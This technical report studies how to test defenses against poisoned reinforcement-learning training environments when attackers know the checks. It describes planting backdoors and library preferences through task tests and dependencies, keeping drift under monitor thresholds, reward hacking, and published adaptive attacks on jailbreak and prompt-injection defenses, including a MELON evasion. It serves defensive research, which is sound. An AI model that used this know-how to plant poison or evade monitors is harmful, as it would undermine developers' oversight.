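# Testing defenses against poisoned training environments with attackers who know the checks

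## Poisoned training environments and the checks against them

A poisoned training environment is a practice task written to teach a language model something its developer does not want. The environment includes the code that runs the task and scores the model's attempts. The behavior the author hopes to instil, called the payload, can range from security holes in the code the model writes to a preference for one company's products. Developers get some of their environments from outside authors, so they check what they receive by running some tests, holding others back, and watching the model for changes during training. The direct way to find out whether these checks would stop an author who knew about them is to build poisoned environments and train models on them. Much of the evidence comes from related problems, such as images altered to fool a classifier or tampered datasets for supervised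 training, and applies only in part.

### How a score becomes training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts the same task several times, and a verifier decides which attempts earn reward. The verifier may be a program, such as unit tests run on the model's code, or another language model acting as a judge. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that attempts scoring above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1.

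The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO uses the group's own scores as the yardstick. Attempt *i* receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a date-parsing task and only the first one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.43, so the first attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches nothing.

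The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. The line that fixed the bug and the line that happened to import a particular library are therefore reinforced or discouraged equally. Over many honest tasks, the effects on most incidental choices average out, because those choices appear in both passing and failing attempts. The author of a poisoned environment can prevent this by making one of these choices correlate with passing.

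### Who writes the environments

Training with reinforcement learning has grown quickly. A product head at the data company Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

Barber and Denain give the fullest public account of the market, based on interviews with 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Specialized startups, older data vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, the AI developers' own teams, and product companies that know their own software all build environments. Most interviewees who gave a price said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.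 Coding environments commonly hold just one task each, typically a code repository with a bug and some tests that fail until the model fixes the bug.

The interviewees struggle with quality control. They said supervising contractors was harder than finding them, and one asked how a buyer can make sure that tasks are "actually verified". These concerns are about honest mistakes and corner-cutting. No interviewee described screening for a task author who is trying to deceive the buyer, though this doesn't prove that no developer does it.

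The supply chain for a task can also be long. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, vendors spend heavily on companies' private code repositories, whose history records bugs and the engineers' fixes, and turn these into coding tasks. Vendors also sell the same product to several developers unless one of them pays for exclusivity, which costs up to four or five times as much, and they have reason to sell quickly because an environment loses value as models improve. One poisoned environment could therefore reach several models, and the person who poisoned it might not work for the vendor that sold it.

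### Where an outsider can interfere

An environment's author typically writes the task statement, the starting files, the list of installed packages, the reference solution and the tests. Gupta and Joshi locate four points at which errors enter the RLVR loop: the reference answers, the rules for extracting the model's answer, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the checker. An outside author can influence all four, but has less access than an insider. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Training*, studied employees and misaligned models with direct access to the training data and the reward mechanism, whereas an outside contributor only submits tasks.

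A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three for AI agents, models that act through tools or a web browser. In each, the attacker wants to plant a backdoor so that the agent behaves normally until a trigger appears in what it reads, then leaks user data to the attacker's server. The attacker knows the format of the agent's inputs and actions but has no access to the weights or the training run.

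In the first threat model, the attacker poses as a data provider and sells demonstrations, some of which pair the trigger with the malicious action. The developer then fine-tunes the model to imitate them. On a customer-service benchmark with 4,000 training samples, the model took the malicious action in 97 percent of test tasks when 100 samples were poisoned, and in none when 40 were.

The second attacker publishes a base model that already contains the backdoor. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean samples, the backdoor still worked more than 90 percent of the time.

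Boisvert and colleagues call the third threat model environment poisoning. Many developers collect demonstrations by recording a strong "teacher" model as it uses websites and tools. An attacker who controls one of those tools hides an instruction in its output, the teacher follows it, and the recording goes into the training set of a smaller model. When 5 percent of the samples were poisoned this way, the smaller model took the malicious action every time it encountered the same hidden instruction, compared with 17 percent of the time without the poisoned training.

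This is close to the danger from a bought RLVR environment, but the mechanism differs. In the experiment, the smaller model learned by imitating recordings that contained the malicious act. In RLVR, the model produces its own attempts. The environment's author controls only the conditions under which those attempts earn reward, and cannot reinforce an act the model never tries. The counts of poisoned samples therefore do not carry over to RLVR. However, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, did plant a backdoor through training prompts alone, without changing the verifier.

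Boisvert and colleagues also trained a backdoored model further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from about 35 to 45 percent, and the backdoor still fired in over 99 percent of cases. The trigger never appeared during this training, and the malicious act did not stop the agent from finishing its task, so the reward did nothing to discourage the backdoor.

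### A running example and its checks

The rest of this discussion uses one invented example. A developer trains a coding model on 10,000 tasks, 200 of which come from one outside contributor. If the contributor is malicious, the poison share (the fraction of tasks the attacker controls) is 2 percent. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, the 200 tasks would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, a typical size for an order.

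The payload is a preference for one of two equivalent date-handling libraries, A over B. It is a marker payload, meaning a harmless stand-in for a dangerous behavior, and anyone can count how often it appears by searching the model's code for the import line. It is also fairly realistic, because models already show similar preferences and a vendor could profit from instilling one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) reports that models lean heavily towards established libraries, and that their use of NumPy, a numerical library, departs from the reference solutions on up to 45 percent of tasks. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models favor particular cloud providers and sometimes swap one service for another in existing code unasked.

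Models can favor one library even without poisoning, so a count of how often the trained model picks library A is weak evidence of poisoning. The developer has to give clean tasks, with both libraries installed, to the trained model and to one trained without the 200 tasks, then compare their choices. The arithmetic below assumes that the model trained without the 200 tasks picks each library half the time.

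The developer runs four checks. Together they form the stack, and they are of three kinds.

**Verifiers.** The first verifier is the contributor's tests, which come with the task and which the model can read. The second is a language model that reads each solution and judges whether it does what the task statement asks. A verifier judges one attempt at a time, and its verdict determines the reward. It has no record of the model's past behavior or its behavior on other tasks. If every solution is correct and happens to use library A, a verifier that judges correctness will rightly pass them all.

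**Held-out checks** are tests that neither the contributor nor the model sees during training. They measure whether the model can do the task or has only learned to satisfy the visible tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used about three original tests for each small Python problem, and about 105 automatically generated ones to score the trained models. Held-out tests like these measure correctness, so they can expose a model's preference for a particular library only if someone has written a test that checks library use.

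**Drift monitors.** A drift monitor is a statistic, followed during training, that raises an alarm when the model's behavior moves too far from a reference, usually the model as it stood before training. A natural candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. GRPO commonly has a KL term already, as a penalty on distance from the reference model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates it from each output as

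D = p_ref/p − log(p_ref/p) − 1

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the output and p_ref the probability under the reference model. D is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. A developer can log the same quantity as an alarm, whether or not it enters the training objective.

Unlike the other checks, the monitor compares the model with the reference model, an earlier version of itself, so it could in principle detect a change that leaves every answer correct. Suppose that at the one token where a solution commits to a library, the reference model splits evenly between two libraries and the poisoned model picks A nine times in ten. Averaged over the poisoned model's choices, D at that token is about 0.37. If the solution is 400 tokens long and the rest of the code follows from the import just as it did before, the average per token is below 0.001. The alarm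 threshold also has to allow for the changes that useful training makes to the model.

### Noise in the verifier and errors that someone has arranged

Verifiers make mistakes even without an attacker. They reward some wrong attempts (false positives, at rate ρ⁺) and reject some right ones (false negatives, at rate ρ⁻). Gupta and Joshi explain that if these errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether the attempt was right, the training signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With both rates at 10 percent, J is 0.8 and the model learns somewhat more slowly. In one experiment they review, flipping the rewards of up to 15 percent of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of a clean run, although performance fell more in other set-ups in the survey.

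When a verifier's errors depend on some property of the attempt, the model can learn to produce or avoid that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with models learning to add and subtract decimals. They modified an otherwise perfect verifier so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy leveled off early. With "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

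They also tried the reverse, a verifier that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The model dropped the format and ended up about as accurate as after clean training. Judged by accuracy, the faulty verifier only caused a delay, but an attacker who wanted the model to stop using the format would have succeeded completely.

The same reasoning applies to the date libraries. Suppose four attempts at one of the contributor's tasks are all correct, two using library A and two using library B. Unpoisoned tests pass all four, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the tests instead compare a date object in a way that only library A's objects satisfy, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model can then learn only about the choice of library from this group. If half of the correct attempts at the contributor's tasks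 use B, the tests wrongly reject only about 1 percent of all correct attempts in the training set. Random errors at that rate would have almost no noticeable effect.

The contributor may not need verifier errors to teach a preference for library A. If the 200 repositories come with A installed and B missing, attempts that import B crash, and the tests correctly fail them. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) similarly contaminated self-modifying coding agents with benchmarks whose tests only the unwanted behavior could pass. An audit of the verifier's error rate would not flag such tasks. Only the comparison on clean tasks can show whether the preference spreads to tasks where both libraries are available.

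### Poisoning and reward hacking

Reward hacking is a more familiar problem with training environments than poisoning, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to it as their main criterion of quality. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes it as "exploiting weaknesses in reward specifications rather than solving the intended task". The model finds these weaknesses itself, and nobody planted them deliberately. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives examples in which agents delete failing tests, patch the verifier while it runs, or read the answer in the repository's version history.

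In environment poisoning, someone has chosen what the model will learn, which changes what a developer should look for. A hacking model collects reward for tasks it has not solved, so its score on the visible tests overstates its ability. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small testbed built around a number puzzle, measures hacking by the gap between passing the tests and getting the mathematics right. The model in the running example shows no such gap, because it solves the date tasks properly and passes the held-out tests too.

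Defenses against hacking have the same limit. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixing verifiers before training misses flaws that surface only as the model improves, and its method patches environments during the run as exploits appear. In 20 controlled experiments, this cut hacking from 36.9 percent to 0.06 percent. The result is impressive for the problem the paper addresses, but a correct solution that uses library A would not trigger a repair, because it exploits nothing.

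Poisoning and reward hacking can overlap. An environment's author could leave a loophole open on purpose so that the model learns to cheat. The hacking is then the payload, and the tools for catching it apply. Other flaws are accidental, and no model deliberately exploits them. Zhang trained small models on the original Python tests, which consistently accept certain wrong programs. Reward during training was 8.4 points too high, but the models finished only 0.2 points lower on the larger suite than models trained on the stricter tests. The share of wrongly rewarded attempts did not grow, and the models seemed to be getting rewarded for mistakes they already made before training.

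Innocent flaws of this kind make it easier for a malicious author to pass off a deliberate flaw as a mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. On 28.5 percent of the tasks, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that the tests accepted. In the same audit, 61.9 percent of the replacement tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. A contributor whose tests are found to reject library B can call it a bug, and the developer would usually have no grounds to disagree.

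## What makes an attack adaptive

Suppose the contributor in the running example learns that the developer checks whether tests reject correct solutions. The contributor can then write correct tests and supply repositories in which library B is missing. This attack is adaptive because the contributor chose the poison in response to the check. Most of what researchers know about adaptive attacks comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies broke nearly all the defenses against adversarial examples that they tested, including many whose designers had reported strong results.

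### The definition and its hard cases

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the designers have completely specified the defense, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. If the designers later change the defense, the attack has to take the change into account. For example, if the developer adds a third verifier after seeing a test poison, that poison is no longer an adaptive attack on the stack.

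A static attack is one the attacker chose before knowing the defense, such as a published set of poisoned tasks or a list of prompts that fooled earlier models. Blocking it is weak evidence that the defense works, since the designers may have tuned the defense to that attack.

Attackers can also run an optimizer, a program that searches for successful attacks automatically. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that running one unchanged against the defended system is not enough, even though every attempt has to get past the defense. Researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against existing defenses, so there is a good chance that the same settings will work badly against a new one. The tester has to ask why the defense might stop the attack, then change the attack accordingly. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses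 in computer vision* (2021) likewise distinguishes adaptive attacks by their aim of getting around a specific defense, since they mostly use ordinary tools.

An attacker who cannot experiment on the developer's model may build the attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers. A transferred attack is adaptive only if the substitute included the defense. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, trained two copies of a digit classifier with the same built-in detector, each on half of the training images, and gave the attacker one copy. Images altered to fool that copy also fooled the other one 98 percent of the time. This attack was adaptive because the attacker designed the images against the defense, even without access to the defender's copy.

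Transferring attacks from a less similar substitute is a poor test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A defense that claims to classify 40 percent of altered images correctly would therefore usually pass such a test even if the claim were false. Success rates can be somewhat higher for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports up to 62.6 percent for attacks on language-model judges transferred from one open model to another.

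An attack is harder to classify when the contributor knows that a drift monitor exists but not its alarm threshold. The definition requires the attacker to use knowledge of the defense, and partial knowledge is enough. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), for instance, measures nine image defenses against an adaptive attacker who cannot see inside the model. If the developer can keep the threshold secret under the threat model, the attack is adaptive when the contributor writes the poison to keep drift low, but not when the contributor knows about the monitor and ignores it.

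An attacker may lose little by not knowing a detector's threshold. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked flagged any image whose representation inside the network was unusual for its class. Without using the detector's threshold, they required each altered image to look more typical than half of the training images, so any threshold that caught it would also have flagged about half of the ordinary ones. The attack worked just as well when the attacker estimated what was typical from 5 percent of the training images, which the defender had not used. However, the alterations had to be nearly twice as large as without the detector, which was large enough that people could begin to notice them.

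A contributor could train a small model on clean coding tasks, record how far it drifts, and keep the poison's drift within that ordinary range. A contributor who knew the monitor's threshold could go right up to it. A developer who reports that a monitor survived an adaptive attack should therefore state whether the attackers knew the threshold.

### Attackers who react during training

Papers on poisoned reinforcement learning often use "adaptive" in another sense, to describe an attacker who changes the poison as training proceeds. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can add an amount δₜ to the learner's reward at every step *t*. They call the attack non-adaptive if δₜ depends only on the current state, the learner's action and the next state, and adaptive if δₜ also depends on how far the learning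 has progressed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an adaptive attacker can force the learner into a chosen behavior in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while a non-adaptive attacker needs exponentially many. For example, if the adaptive attacker needed *n*² steps for *n* states and the non-adaptive attacker needed 2ⁿ, a problem with 20 states would take the first 400 steps and the second about a million.

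*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) similarly calls an attacker adaptive for using a record of the learner's past interactions. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dynamic adaptive adversary" and proves limits on the damage such an attacker can do to some simple learners. It contrasts this attacker with a static one, who corrupts the data once before training starts. Under that definition, a contributor who knew every check perfectly and delivered all 200 tasks on the first day would be static.

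In this report, an attack is "adaptive" if the attacker fitted it to the defense and "dynamic" if the attacker reacts during training. An attack can have either property without the other. If a contributor studies the checks and then delivers all 200 tasks at once, the attack is adaptive but not dynamic. Another contributor might know nothing of the checks but deliver 50 tasks a month, try out each new version of the model, and strengthen the poison whenever the preference for library A seems too weak. That attack is dynamic but not adaptive.

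Attackers also differ in what they can observe. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) studies attackers who intervene during training, only some of whom can see the learner's internals.

Most environment authors probably can't achieve the speed-up that Zhang and colleagues proved. Their proof assumes an attacker who watches the learner and can alter every reward. A contributor's test file normally gives the same attempt the same score throughout training, which makes it non-adaptive in their sense. To react to the learner, the contributor would need to replace files or deliver more tasks during training.

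### Three rounds of broken image defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Each detector was meant to flag altered images so that the system could reject them. Many of the designers had relied on weak attacks or tested only on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner first used a stronger standard attack that was not tailored to the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. They then tailored an attack to each detector. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

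A detector could do much worse against an attacker who knew about it. One detector caught 98.5 percent of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an undefended model.

Attacks fitted to a defense did not always work on the first try. Another detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and optimized against it, but the detector still caught 60 percent of the images. They traced the failure to a function that their optimizer handled badly. They then looked for images that many copies of the network, each with random parts switched off, would all mislabel in the same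 way, and this fooled the defense 98 percent of the time. The first attempt alone would have made the detector look fairly good. They still considered it the most effective of the ten, because on color photographs it forced them to make changes about five times as large, though still invisible to people.

The following year, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The usual attack on an image classifier relies on the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the error. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless by adding randomness, abrupt steps or very long chains of computation. Images that would fool the classifier still existed, but the usual attack could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues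 found them in other ways, breaking six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially.

One of these defenses randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers tried attacks on a few fixed resizings, which left accuracy at 32.8 percent, and dismissed an attack on the whole range as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack by averaging the gradient over random samples, and accuracy fell to zero.

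They could not disprove the claims made for the other two defenses. Both used adversarial training, in which the designers alter images and train the classifier to label them correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of designers who tested their defenses against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still got around all thirteen defenses they examined, although some kept part of their robustness. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had optimized a quantity that did not really measure the attack's success, so even a perfect optimizer could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

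One of the thirteen defenses deliberately destroyed the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had warned against relying on this. Its designers also tested it with attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, which they called the strongest attacks available to someone who cannot see inside the model. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to each image, accuracy fell from the claimed 50 percent to 0.16 percent.

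Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to cover a variety of ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defenses fail in general. But they chose the defenses before knowing how the attacks would turn out, and they reported all thirteen.

The problem remains unsolved for images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains effective in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Methods with mathematical proofs typically cover only alterations smaller than some that are already invisible to people.

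### Changing what the attack aims for

A detector called The Odds are Odd, which Tramèr and colleagues broke, resembles a drift monitor in comparing a statistic with a threshold. An image classifier gives each possible class a score and picks the highest. Let L be the lead of the chosen class over another class. The detector adds random noise to the image many times and calculates

D = L(image) − average of L(image + noise)

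The detector rejects the image if D is too large for any of the other classes. The designers assumed that noise would barely affect the lead on an ordinary image but sharply shrink it on an altered one.

An example with invented numbers shows why the standard attacks failed. Suppose the threshold is 2 and noise reduces an ordinary image's lead from 6 to 5.5, so D is 0.5. One standard attack maximizes the classifier's error. It produces a wrong answer with an abnormally large lead of, say, 25, which noise cuts to 12, so D is 13. Another standard attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The lead is then only 0.1, and noise easily tips the classifier back to the correct class, giving a lead of −4 and a D of 4.1. The detector catches both attacks because both values of D exceed 2.

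The designers had tried to anticipate an attacker who knew about the noise. They reran the error-maximizing attack, averaging over random noise so that the model would still give the wrong answer when noise was added. Few of these images evaded detection, because the attack still maximized the error, which made the model's answers abnormally confident.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the aim. They took an ordinary image from another class and altered the target image until the classifier gave it nearly the same scores. In symbols, they minimized

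‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z stands for the full list of class scores, x′ is the altered image and xₜ the ordinary one. The altered image then had an ordinary lead, and in most cases an ordinary resistance to noise came with it. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4 percent. Against the new attack it dropped to 17 percent, and when Tramèr and colleagues averaged the new objective over random noise as well, it dropped to zero. A more expensive version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, did worse than the basic one against the first form of the attack and caught only 10 percent. With ten sources, the designers had had to loosen the thresholds to avoid rejecting too many ordinary images.

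A contributor faces a comparable choice. Poison that makes the model choose library A as often as possible corresponds to the error-maximizing attack, and it is the kind a drift monitor is most likely to detect. The contributor could instead aim for a moderate preference that causes no more drift than honest date-handling tasks would.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported the same pattern in language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for a user. They criticize designers in this field for usually testing with a fixed list of known prompts or a generic optimizer with little compute, and consider this worse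 than practice in image research a decade earlier.

The attacks used four methods, each of which repeatedly proposes a prompt, scores the result and revises the prompt. The gradient method swaps individual tokens according to their estimated effect. In the reinforcement-learning method, a language model writes attacks and learns from their scores through GRPO. In the search method, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

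For each defense they chose the methods most likely to succeed. Success rates exceeded 90 percent for most of the 12, although the majority of the designers had originally reported rates near zero. Three of the defenses against prompt injection allow a direct comparison on AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools:

| Defense | How it works | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive search |
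|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special delimiters | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains the model to resist jailbreaks. Four of the defenses were filters, separate models that label a text as safe or unsafe, much as the second verifier in the running example judges a solution. The search attack beat three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent. After each attempt, the attacker received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which helped considerably.

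Nasr and colleagues tested a defense called MELON against an attacker who had only feedback, and then against one who also knew the design. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the untrusted text, and MELON raises an alarm. The search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without any description of MELON, because trial and error found injections that took effect only in the first run. When the attacker had a full description, the search soon produced injections with an added instruction for any system doing a summary to disregard the malicious instructions, and success rose to 95 percent.

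Human attackers did better than the automated search. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favors the humans because it compares the best result from hundreds of people with that of a single program. It still shows that a defense can survive a good automated attack and be breakable. Nasr and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the defenses, because they tested them on different benchmarks.

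### How much of this applies to poisoning

None of these experiments involved a poisoned training environment, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate how often the developer's four checks would fail. But developers testing defenses against poisoned environments seem likely to make the same mistakes, since those mistakes have little to do with images or prompts. Nasr and colleagues list defenses against poisoning and backdoors among those that later attacks have broken. A developer who has tested the checks only on known poisons has the same kind of evidence that the designers of Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign had.

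The attacks themselves carry over less well. Someone attacking an image classifier can calculate how each pixel affects its answer. A contributor could not practically do this for one line in a test file, because the model goes through thousands of training updates on 10,000 tasks, most of which other people wrote.

A contributor also gets feedback far more slowly than a prompt attacker, who typically has an answer within seconds or minutes. The contributor finds out whether a poison worked only after a training run. The reinforcement-learning attack used up to 160 attempts on each example, in 32 sessions of five. If a training run took one day, 160 attempts in a row would take more than five months. The gradient method in its usual configuration makes 256,000 queries to optimize a single short string, and nobody could repeat a training run that often.

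A contributor therefore has to rely more on knowing the design of the checks. The MELON experiment gives only a rough idea of how much that knowledge would help. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time with feedback alone and 95 percent with both feedback and knowledge, but a contributor may have good knowledge and almost no feedback, which neither figure covers.

The contributor could make up for some of the missing feedback by training a smaller model on the poisoned tasks, with imitations of the developer's checks in place, but the poison might not transfer to the developer's model. In the image experiments, attacks developed on a substitute model transferred very well when it had the same design and defense as the target, and often badly otherwise. Those attacks altered inputs to finished models, whereas a poison would have to transfer through an entire training run on different data.

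Contributors might also use what they learn from one customer against the next. The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts out knowing neither the learner nor the environment, and watches a series of learners train one after another. Vendors who sell the same tasks to several developers, or to one developer for several generations of a model, have a similar opportunity. They would see much less, though, because they can usually only question the finished model, while the attacker in the study observes every action and can change every reward.

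A contributor may also lose more by failing. Someone whose prompt fails can try another, but a contributor whose tasks raise suspicion may lose the contract. This gives a real attacker reason to be cautious.

The developer's own testers face fewer of these constraints. They know every check and threshold, can train small models repeatedly, and lose nothing when a poison is caught. Experience with images and prompts suggests they will still have to design much of each attack by hand. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

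## How a test poison is built against a whole stack of checks

A tester who attacks several checks at once has conflicting goals. The poison should change the trained model as much as possible, but the tasks, the solutions and the training run should not trigger any of the checks. Writing these goals as an optimization problem makes it easier to see which checks actually restrict the attacker and why the search takes so much compute.

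### The problem in symbols

Let C be the clean tasks and P the poisoned ones. In the running example, C has 9,800 tasks and P has 200. The model starts with weights θ₀, has weights θₜ after *t* training steps, and ends with θ_N. Let m(θ) be how often a model with weights θ shows the marker payload on clean tasks. Here, that is the share of date-handling solutions that import library A when both libraries are available. The tester chooses P to

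maximize m(θ_N)

subject to four conditions:

- |P| ≤ ε · |C ∪ P|, which keeps the poison within the allowed share ε, here 2 percent.
- Vⱼ(x, y) = pass for every verifier *j*, every poisoned task *x* and every correct solution *y* that uses library A.
- Hₖ(θ_N) ≥ hₖ for every held-out check *k*, where hₖ is the score the developer requires of the trained model.
- D(θₜ, θ₀) ≤ τ at every step *t*, where D is the drift statistic and τ the threshold for an alarm.

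Each θₜ comes from one training update to θₜ₋₁ on tasks drawn from C and P. The drift condition applies to every step because an alarm partway through training would expose the attack even if the drift later fell.

To find out how a candidate set P affects m or the drift, the tester has to run all N updates, and do so again for each new candidate. This is a bilevel problem, in which the outer level chooses the data and the inner level trains a model on them. Solving such problems exactly is generally intractable, even for simple models.

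Reinforcement learning adds two complications. The model learns from its own attempts, so a poisoned task early in the run changes what the model tries later, including on clean tasks. The attempts are also random, so two runs on the same 10,000 tasks can produce models with different preferences. The tester therefore needs to average m over several runs.

### The same problem for a spam filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied a version of this problem small enough to solve approximately. They attacked linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of an email or an image and compare the total with a cutoff. The attacker tried to cause as many classification mistakes as possible by adding poisoned examples amounting to at most 3 percent of the clean data. Before training, the defender scored every example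 with an anomaly detector and discarded the most unusual 5 percent of each class. None of the older poisoning attacks they tried got past these detectors.

Their own attacks had to get past five of them:

| Detector | What it discards | How the poison got past |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Points far from the average of their class | Staying within the limit |
| Slab | Points far from that average along the line joining the two classes' averages | Staying within the limit |
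| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Clustering |
| SVD | Points lying outside the few directions in which most of the data varies | Clustering |
| Nearest neighbors | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | Clustering |

Clustering works because the last three detectors learn what is normal from data that already contain the poison. A single strange email stands out because it has no close neighbors, but if the training set contains six copies of it, each copy has five neighbors at distance zero.

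Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier and a fixed, convex region of allowed points, an attacker loses nothing by putting all the poison in a few places. For any set of poisoned points, some pair of distinct points, one in each class and repeated as often as necessary, can produce the same weights. A defender could throw out exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

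The L2 and slab detectors are harder to fool, because 3 percent of the data can barely move the average of a class. Koh and colleagues therefore kept each poisoned point within these detectors' limits. They repeatedly moved the point in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, and whenever it crossed a limit, they moved it back to the nearest permitted position.

Finding that direction normally means retraining the classifier after each small move. They avoided this with an estimate of how the trained weights θ̂ respond to a change in one poisoned point *x*:

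dθ̂/dx = −H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x

where ℓ is the classifier's loss on that point and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The formula replaces the whole inner level with one calculation. It assumes that training ends at the minimum of a fixed loss, which is true of a linear classifier. Training in RLVR has no such fixed endpoint, because the model keeps producing new attempts, so a tester can't use the same shortcut there.

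On the Enron collection of 4,137 training emails, 3 percent poison (about 124 emails) raised the spam filter's error from 3 to 24 percent. On film reviews from the site IMDB, error rose from 12 to 29 percent. The older gradient attack, adjusted only to respect the limits, could not push the Enron error above 10 percent. Success varied a lot between datasets. The one attack described as a direct gradient search had almost no effect on handwritten digits, where earlier work had proved that the L2 and slab detectors withstand small amounts of poison.

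Two of the five detectors, nearest neighbors and SVD, barely constrained the attack. Koh and colleagues ran the detectors one at a time and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error under each one. The poison was built to evade all five, but the experiment did not test a defender who used all five at once.

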